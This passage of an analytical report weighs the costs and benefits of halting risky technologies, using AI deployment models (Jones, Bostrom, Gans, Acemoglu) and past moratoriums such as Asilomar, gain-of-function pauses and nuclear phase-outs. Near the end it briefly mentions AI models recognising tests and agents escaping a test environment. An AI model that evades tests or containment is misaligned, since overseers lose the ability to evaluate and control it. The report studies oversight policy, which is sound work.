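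The result is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions. It can fail when planners choose how much to invest and the benefits do not rise in proportion to the investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another.

### The grid over ten years

Suppose the yearly risk of failure is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, the two are equally likely, and the planners will learn which is true after one year. They look ten years ahead and do not discount the future.

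Without a fall-back, AI control is worth 398 million euros a year if the risk is low and minus 1.6 billion if it is high, an average of about minus 600 million. Deploying it irrevocably therefore has an expected loss of 6.0 billion over ten years. If the planners wait, they have a 50 per cent chance of learning that the risk is low and gaining 398 million a year for the remaining nine years, or 3.58 billion in total. Otherwise they refuse the technology and gain nothing, so waiting is worth about 1.8 billion on average.

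| Choice today | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 | If the risk is 1 in 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fall-back available** | | | |
| Deploy irrevocably | +€3.98 billion | −€16.0 billion | −€6.0 billion |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then choose | +€3.58 billion | 0 | +€1.8 billion |
| **Fall-back available** | | | |
| Deploy with it at once, then choose | +€3.83 billion | +€0.50 billion | +€2.17 billion |
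| Wait a year, then choose | +€3.58 billion | +€0.45 billion | +€2.02 billion |

If the planners have a fall-back, they should deploy at once. They earn an average of 150 million in the first year and learn as much as they would by waiting. After that year, they drop the fall-back if the risk is low and keep it if the risk is high. Dropping it is sensible only because the example assumes that they then know for certain which is true, and no real study could give them that certainty. If they kept the fall-back whatever they learned, deploying at once would still be better, because it would be worth 1.50 billion and waiting would be worth 1.35 billion.

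This also shows why a large value of learning does not always justify a delay. Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning to someone who waits from the net value of waiting. If a country with a fall-back waits, the year's news is worth about 670 million euros to it, because the news raises the value of waiting from 1.35 to 2.02 billion. But the net value of waiting is minus 150 million, because the country could have had the same news while running the controller.

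### When the year teaches little

If planners learn nothing during the year, those without a fall-back still face even odds and refuse the technology, so waiting is worth nothing, the same as refusing for good. For those with a fall-back, the delay costs 150 million. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

Most real studies fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is no fall-back and a year's study has a 1 in 10 chance of settling the question. Waiting is then worth about 180 million euros, and the country could reasonably spend up to that much on the study. A misleading study is more dangerous than an inconclusive one. If a study clears every safe controller but also a quarter of the dangerous ones, the losses from those mistakes cancel the whole value of waiting.

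As the rule of three showed, a short pilot provides very little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the controller runs the whole grid for a year without a failure. Even a controller with a 1 in 100 annual risk of failure would do that 99 times out of 100, so the probability that this controller is the dangerous kind falls only from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent. Deployment without a fall-back would have a positive expected value only once that probability fell below about 20 per cent, which would take about 139 failure-free years.

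A pilot project can still reveal common faults, such as misread sensors, and show whether operators can take over in time. To learn about the rare disaster, the planners would do better to spend the year inspecting any code that the automatic protection and the restart procedure share. Anyone who proposes a temporary refusal should therefore be able to name the study that will take place during it.

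The planners can also reduce the need to wait by making deployment easier to undo. *Applying a Precautionary Approach to Mobile Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Nijsingh, van Bergen and Wild, 2020) recommended this for a technology that governments had to judge quickly. It called for laws that expire, local experiments before any national launch, and separate devices such as keychains rather than phone apps, because people can throw a keychain away. For the grid, the equivalent would be a contract that lapses unless parliament renews it, covering one region at first, with the human operators still employed.

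### Learning from time and learning from use

Two economic models of AI adoption give nearly opposite advice because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a risk-neutral planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. With probability μ, the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year and damages every sector that uses the technology, and the damage is greater when the technology is more capable. Each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

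A sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage per unit of quality, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster, multiplied by the sector's resulting loss, which is its old output plus all future damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

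Faster growth can justify slower adoption. The damage term is divided by ρ − gₙ, so with a discount rate of 4 per cent, a given yearly damage is multiplied by 71 if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and by 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

In their example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With the slower growth rate, the best plan reaches full adoption after about 40 years, when the probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 3 per cent. With the faster rate, full adoption takes almost 60 years, and the probability has fallen to about 1 per cent by then.

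The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate almost equal to the discount rate, which gives distant damage great weight. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of years, but it can also reverse. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be right if regulation prevents misuse, and that experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile if people learn about the danger from early use. They also find that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which would make a national grid one of the last places to use it.

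In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls learning that requires no adoption "lab learning" and argues that some harms appear only in use. For instance, researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory how a new social media algorithm will change the behaviour of millions of people. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

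Suppose using a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and ignore discounting. If nobody can learn anything, a planner should adopt it when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a 40 per cent chance, because the first period also provides information. But if adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully only when the chance is below about 14 per cent, and at 25 per cent should adopt at half scale. Gans finds more generally that the ability to learn raises the acceptable chance of harm when adoption is reversible, and lowers the acceptable chance for full adoption when it is not.

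| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, while pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, while pessimists do not change |

Gans is persuasive about harms that show up quickly and often, such as fraud or misinformation. His model fits rare disasters poorly because he assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period. If a year's use revealed the grid controller's risk, a reversible deployment without a fall-back would be worth about 1.2 billion euros. Since a year's use reveals almost nothing about that risk, the planners would instead take on an expected loss of 600 million euros. Gans also finds that when people learn from use and can reverse adoption, spending money to limit harm makes learning less valuable. The grid's fall-back also makes learning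 less valuable, because it lets the planners deploy without first settling the dispute about the risk.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Jones assumes that people already know the size of the risk, so they have nothing to learn by waiting. In this model, it is best to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That value is now about 6 in the United States, so it is best not to start at all if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 per cent.

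The value of life rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them but they would still lose everything by dying. How quickly it rises depends on the parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones gets these results with a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
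| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the best policy in the model is not to start in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures. When γ is 1, the difference between them changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. The forecasts of AI catastrophe described earlier differ by far more than a factor of two. The model is useful for identifying which assumptions people disagree about, but governments cannot use it to decide what to do.

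The case for caution is weaker if AI also lengthens lives through better medicine, because the gains and losses are then both in years of life. Much larger risks become acceptable, even when γ is 2 or more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion: with realistic risk aversion, a planner may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. The result reverses if extra consumption can improve people's wellbeing without limit, which Growiec and Prettner consider unrealistic.

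Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that a pause would make AI safer. Tom Houlden added this in an extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code for finding the best length of pause, and pausing is the best choice in some cases under the corrected code.

### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against a long wait. He compares launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies. With a probability of failure *x*,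 launching at once raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, while about 170,000 people a day die of disease, ageing and other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when the initial risk is high and progress on safety is slow but not negligible. For many settings, he recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, because researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study. If they can also test it, they should not fix a launch date in advance, but launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and keep working on it if it fails.

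Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The real number is about 62 million, because most people who can expect to live for decades die near the end of that period. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, Bostrom's death rate implies that another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. With the real death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough. The correction matters less for a delay of several decades, because many of today's adults would die during it.

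Several other changes favour a longer wait. One is to include risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Another is to assume progress against ageing without superintelligence, which would let most people survive a delay of decades. The most important is to count future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting them can justify even very long delays if these lower the risk of extinction.

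A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that its conclusion depends almost entirely on leaving out future people and that most readers would not realise this. Bostrom replied that political decisions usually rest on an even narrower basis than his model, because voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived and relatively little to living people in other countries. That may be true of politics, but it does not justify leaving future people out. People alive now may object too. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, writing at 58, calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

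Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. Research could move to military programmes or to less careful countries. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to control. These dangers depend on how governments carry out a pause, so his timing model does not measure them.

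### Small failures and later disasters

All these models treat disaster as something to avoid, but a small failure can also be a warning. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures which prevent early failures may make things worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so a kind onlooker should refuse.

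Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer in this way. A simple calculation shows how much depends on premise 1. Suppose the damage from a failure grows by 10 per cent a year and a safety measure lowers the yearly failure rate from 20 to 12 per cent. If the failure rate is *h*, the damage grows at rate *r* and nobody ever stops the technology, the expected damage from the first failure is *h* / (*h* − *r*) times what it would be today. The table also gives the result if people stop the technology after a fixed period.

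| When people stop the technology | Expected damage at a 20% failure rate | Expected damage at a 12% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| After 15 years | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| After 20 years | 1.73 | 1.98 |
| Never | 2 | 6 |

If people use the technology forever, the safety measure triples the expected damage. If they stop within about 15 years, the measure does not raise the expected damage, and over ten years it lowers the damage. The argument is therefore strongest against safety measures that only postpone a certain disaster, and it fails if people use the extra time to make the technology truly safe or to give it up.

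Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from *optimists*, who reject premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stay safe forever, but they do not make failure certain.

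*Mitigators* reject premise 2 and want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The paper replies that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and may also delay failure until AI is more dangerous. But it accepts that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them. The grid's fall-back does both, because it lets operators switch off a controller they distrust and shortens the blackout if the controller fails. The fall-back would lose much of its value only if the controller took on tasks that the operators could no longer perform.

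*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but the police should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the future of AI is much less certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Holists also argue that people learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the case for withholding chalk from a climber applies again on every later climb, but they admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end climbing for good.

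Even if early failures teach people something, causing or permitting them is a poor way to learn. A regional blackout can reveal that the protection and the restart procedure share software, but an inspection can reveal this without hurting anyone. Operators who prevent small failures may also stop looking for their causes. The planners can guard against that by recording every near miss and investigating it as thoroughly as they would a blackout.

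## What earlier refusals and moratoriums cost and prevented

Mistaken refusals are much harder to detect than mistaken approvals, because people can count the victims of an approval but nobody keeps records of a medicine that was never developed. The history of halts therefore gives only a rough idea of how often refusal is a mistake. The most useful cases are halts that ended, after which people could find out how dangerous the activity was, and nuclear shutdowns, where economists could measure the harm from whatever replaced the reactors.

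### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. They feared that a harmless bacterium given certain genes might resist antibiotics, make a toxin or cause cancer, and then escape from the laboratory. Nobody could estimate how likely this was. *Trust in Science* quotes their concern about infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance".

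On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy. Other work could continue, though Berg and his colleagues advised caution with animal DNA. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it.

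Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines. They still had very little data, but they had a test for resuming, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises as matching the effectiveness of containment to the estimated risk. Scientists could apply this test without agreeing on the true risk, because an experiment that looked more dangerous needed stronger barriers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated.

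The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be largely wrong. Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the concerns about dangerous new microbes "greatly overstated" in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

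The mistake did little harm to research, however, because the pause covered a few experiments for seven months and biologists had plenty of other work to do. The guidelines probably did more harm than the pause, since they prohibited some research for longer. Useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer attribute this to unexpected technical difficulties. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, eight years after the letter.

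Berg and Singer helped organise the conference, so they had an interest in calling it a success. The safety record is easier to check than their account of the politics, but it mainly covers accidents. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, and fifty years of safe laboratory work is weak evidence about what a malicious expert could do.

### Research on more dangerous viruses

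The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more virulent or better at spreading. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes how two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that it would escape, or that someone would use the published methods to make a weapon. In January 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

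In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects. According to *The New York Times*, the NIH later exempted ten of them.

The experts disagreed far more than the grid planners do. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working on such flu viruses had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, which could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that the risk was less than once in 33 billion years, more than three million times lower than even their lowest estimate. If Fouchier's argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their lowest estimate were correct in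 that case, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 10 million, more than three thousand times what he calculated.

The pause produced a long risk assessment but did not resolve this dispute. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky projects one by one. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, but nobody had agreed on how much risk was too much. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the following years.

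The dispute therefore returned, with more political anger after Covid-19. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the NIH identified more than 40 projects as possibly dangerous, including studies of tuberculosis, a disease the 2014 pause had not covered. Because there was no shared definition of dangerous research, the new halt covered more work than the 2014 pause and was harder to end.

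Nobody knows whether either halt prevented a pandemic. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate is right, stopping ten laboratories for three years would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of preventing one. The absence of a disaster afterwards therefore cannot show whether the halt was justified.

### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

In 1998 the European Union approved its last genetically modified (GM) crop of the decade. The following year Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. People feared that the crops would cause allergies, harm insects or pass their genes to wild plants. Laboratories could test for some of these effects, but long-term changes in ecosystems were much harder to predict.

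While Europe withheld new approvals for GM products, its farmers grew conventional crops, but its livestock continued to eat imported GM soya. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay in approvals at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had been undue. By then, the Commission had already ended the moratorium, in 2004, by approving a type of sweetcorn for import, and the labelling rules were in force.

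Cultivation never really recovered. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. The 2003 rules met the five countries' stated condition, but people who opposed the crops for other reasons still opposed them.

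Little evidence has emerged to support the health fears about GM crops. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than conventional ones, though they described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. A 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced the quantity of pesticide used by 37 per cent. Europe probably lost less than these averages imply, because the gains were larger in developing countries and European farmers already controlled pests well. Some of the harm occurred outside Europe. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused GM maize as aid, partly to protect its exports to Europe.

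### Mirror-image bacteria

Most biological molecules come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*) that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses and predators that normally limit bacterial populations could not attack it. It might then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment. They called for a halt to work aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that these would not be dangerous.

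No laboratory can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade, so its members had to reason from biological mechanisms without data. A mirror bacterium might starve because it could not use many ordinary nutrients, but the group replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could alter the bacterium to use more kinds. This case is stronger than the one in 1974 because scientists can describe each step from escape to infection, though it still does not give a probability.

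Scientists have lost little so far by refusing to build mirror cells. They can still make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and can build synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. Kate Adamala, one of the 38 scientists who warned against mirror cells, had been working towards one and gave up the project.

The halt remains voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium in 2025, and scientists have since discussed where to draw the line. The hardest question is whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, since it would help both drug makers and anyone trying to build a whole mirror cell. If the halt succeeds, nobody will ever observe how dangerous a mirror bacterium would have been, so critics could call the warning a false alarm and its defenders would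 be unable to prove them wrong.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Refusing a technology costs more when people already use it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors because it feared another earthquake or tsunami and no longer trusted its safety rules. Power companies burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

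*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates how much less electricity people used as these prices rose, and how many more died in cold weather as a result. It compares regions whose prices rose by different amounts because they had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. It estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. The paper compares the 1,280 with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima.

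That comparison does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could not prevent evacuation deaths that had already happened or would have happened anyway. The relevant benefit is the harm it prevented from further accidents. Fifty reactors running for four years would have added 200 reactor-years. At the world's rate of about three serious accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of another accident would have been 3 per cent. With about 2,300 deaths per accident, the number that Fukushima prefecture now attributes to the disaster's aftermath, the shutdown would have saved about 70 lives on average. The accident rate would have to be nearly 20 times higher for the shutdown to save as many people as died in the 21 cities alone.

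Japan's coastal reactors may well have been more dangerous than the world average, though a factor of 20 is a lot. The death count also leaves out the land and homes that people lose in an accident and, on the other side, deaths from the extra air pollution.

The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka trace additional deaths to government campaigns to save electricity, particularly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both effects stem from the shortage, but a government could have reduced them without restarting a reactor, by subsidising heating for poor households and telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

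Japan set new safety rules that reactors had to meet before restarting. The rules took effect in 2013, the first reactor restarted under them in 2015, and fourteen were running again by the end of 2024.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany's government reversed a recent decision to extend the lives of its 17 reactors. It closed eight almost at once and the last three in April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the cost using hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model of which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and net imports of electricity mainly replaced the lost nuclear power.

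"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates the social cost of the phase-out at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier working paper estimated 1,100 deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year, and people still quote the $12 billion figure. Perrow's chart of technologies left out this kind of routine harm.

The team concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about 175 billion euros. At the worldwide rate of serious accidents, ten German reactors would have one in about 670 years, so closing them would prevent an expected loss of about 260 million euros a year. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate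 of the phase-out's annual cost. An accident would have to cost about 2 trillion euros for the expected loss to equal that estimate.

Critics question the study's comparison more than its arithmetic. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Berkeley researcher Mark Delucchi considered the study's question too narrow because everyone already knew that coal was probably worse than nuclear power. He thought it was more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. By 2017, Germany's new wind, solar and hydroelectric power produced more than enough to replace the closed reactors. Had the reactors stayed open, this power could have replaced coal instead, reducing coal use by a third. That assumes Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept them open. If voters and investors supported renewables partly because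 nuclear power was ending, the true cost is lower.

Later estimates differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* finds that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ almost entirely in how much coal they assume replaced the reactors. WePlanet assumes that fossil fuels, nearly all coal, replaced almost all the lost output, which is hard to reconcile with the role of imports that Jarvis and colleagues found.

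The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that debates about nuclear power often focus on an extreme accident rather than the average risk. In effect, people apply maximin to a list of outcomes that includes a meltdown but omits the deaths from coal. The German case is the clearest evidence that refusing a technology can be a mistake even when its danger is real.

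### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency collected cases of the opposite mistake, acting too late on warnings, in two reports, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). Their 34 case studies include asbestos, leaded petrol, benzene and mercury pollution. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898. The 2001 report cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved about 19 billion euros if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

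According to the OECD, the agency found in most of its historical cases that by the time there was strong evidence of cause, the harm had become "more diverse and widespread than when first identified". The agency also thinks that fast innovation makes this problem worse, because by the time researchers have shown that a product is harmful, its maker has often changed it and can claim that the new version is safe. AI developers replace their models within months, so a careful study of harm could easily be about a model that nobody uses any more.

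These cases show how much harm ignoring a warning can do, but not how often warnings are right, because the agency mostly chose hazards already known to have caused harm. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and people warn about 9 of those and 27 of the 90 safe ones. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that people had warned about 9 out of 10 of them. A government that refused all 36 technologies people warned about would be wrong about 27 of them.

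In the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They agreed with the critics about only four: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Their reasons for rejecting the others included that the risk was real, that the science was still unsettled, or that governments had never regulated the product.

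The critics' own list was a fair source of cases, and the result shows that many popular stories about needless regulation are wrong. But the share of refusals that were mistakes could still be higher than 4 or 5 per cent, because the list includes only alarms that people complained about, and unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms. More importantly, Hansen and Tickner ask only whether the hazard was real. Germany's nuclear phase-out would pass that test because radiation is dangerous, even though the phase-out probably caused far more deaths than it prevented.

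The verdict can also depend on when people make it. The OECD imagines a regulator deciding whether to allow the first steam engines while knowing about global warming. Refusal might have looked right, but it would have prevented the rise in living standards that followed. The OECD would allow such a technology with pilots and regular reviews, but this approach has the same limits as Collingridge's trial and error.

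### Which conditions hold for AI

| Halt | Who had to stop | What people used instead | Test for resuming | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research field | Other experiments | Containment that matched the estimated risk | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding | Holders of US grants | Safer virus research | Review of each project, with no agreed limit on risk | 3 years, then again from 2025 |
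| GM crops in the EU | Seed companies | Conventional crops and imported GM feed | Labelling and tracing rules | About 5 years, with little cultivation since |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells | Compelling evidence of safety | Since December 2024 |
| Japanese reactors | About ten companies | Gas, coal and oil | New safety rules | 2 to 4 years for the first restarts, longer for most |
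| German reactors | Four companies | Coal, imports and renewables | None | Permanent |

Six cases are too few to prove what makes a halt work, but the pattern is fairly clear. A halt is easier to start when few people need persuading, and it lasts if outsiders can see whether anyone is breaking it, as they can with a reactor. The harm a halt does depends mostly on what people use instead. The substitute was harmless when scientists paused recombinant DNA work, but deadly when Germany closed its nuclear plants. A test for when to resume keeps a halt short, but only if both supporters and opponents of the technology accept it.

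Few companies can afford to train frontier AI models, so a government could easily identify those that do. But once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone with suitable computers can run it. The companies also have much more to lose than the biologists of 1974. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, because economic interests and conflicts of values had become entrenched. He argued that scientists at Asilomar raised the alarm about their own work and settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. Several AI companies have also warned about their own work while continuing to sell it.

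AI development is also only partly visible from outside. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand, but outsiders cannot tell whether the computers are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Small improvements in training methods are even harder to detect. An inspector would need access to a company's records, and METR's experience with Anthropic shows how much of the evidence a company may keep from the public.

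The fall-backs described earlier could substitute for many uses of AI, but not all. A hospital that depends on the newest model for diagnosis may have nothing as good, and its patients would then suffer harm like that from Germany's coal. The earlier halts support Collingridge's point that control is easier early. Mirror bacteria are easy to refuse because nobody uses them, whereas Germany had to replace power stations that supplied about a quarter of its electricity.

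There is no agreed test for when AI development could resume after a halt. The closest equivalent to the Asilomar rule would match a model's isolation and safeguards to its measured abilities, as company capability thresholds already do in part. Biologists could check whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but AI developers have to rely on tests that a model may recognise as tests, and on containment that has failed at least once, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Until developers and their critics accept a common measure, an AI halt is likely to resemble the gain-of-function pauses, which ended or continued for political reasons while the dispute about the risk remained unresolved.

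## Deciding what to stop, for how long and on what conditions

A developer ordered not to deploy an AI system can still train it, use it internally and let selected customers try it. Any of these activities can cause harm, so whoever orders a halt must decide which to stop and what has to change before they can resume.

### Between full release and a ban

| Measure | Harm it can prevent | Evidence that should end it | Who should judge |
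|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored internal use | Misuse by the public | Skilled outsiders try to get dangerous help from the model and fail | Testers from outside the company |
| Staged release | Faults that appear in ordinary use | Few serious incidents among early users, over enough use to reveal them | The developer, with a regulator able to object |
| Release with abilities blocked | Misuse of one ability, such as hacking | Defenders have repaired the weaknesses that the ability exposes | A government agency that knows the field |
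| Pause in training | Escape, theft or misbehaviour inside the company | Containment withstands deliberate attempts to break it, and the model behaves well in tests it does not recognise | Independent evaluators with access to company records |
| Moratorium on all developers | Harm from any model above some level of ability | A widely accepted demonstration that people can control such models | Governments acting together |

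The last two columns are recommendations, but in practice the developer usually sets the conditions and decides whether it has met them. A permanent ban has no condition for resuming, so it makes sense only for a harm that new evidence is unlikely to make acceptable.

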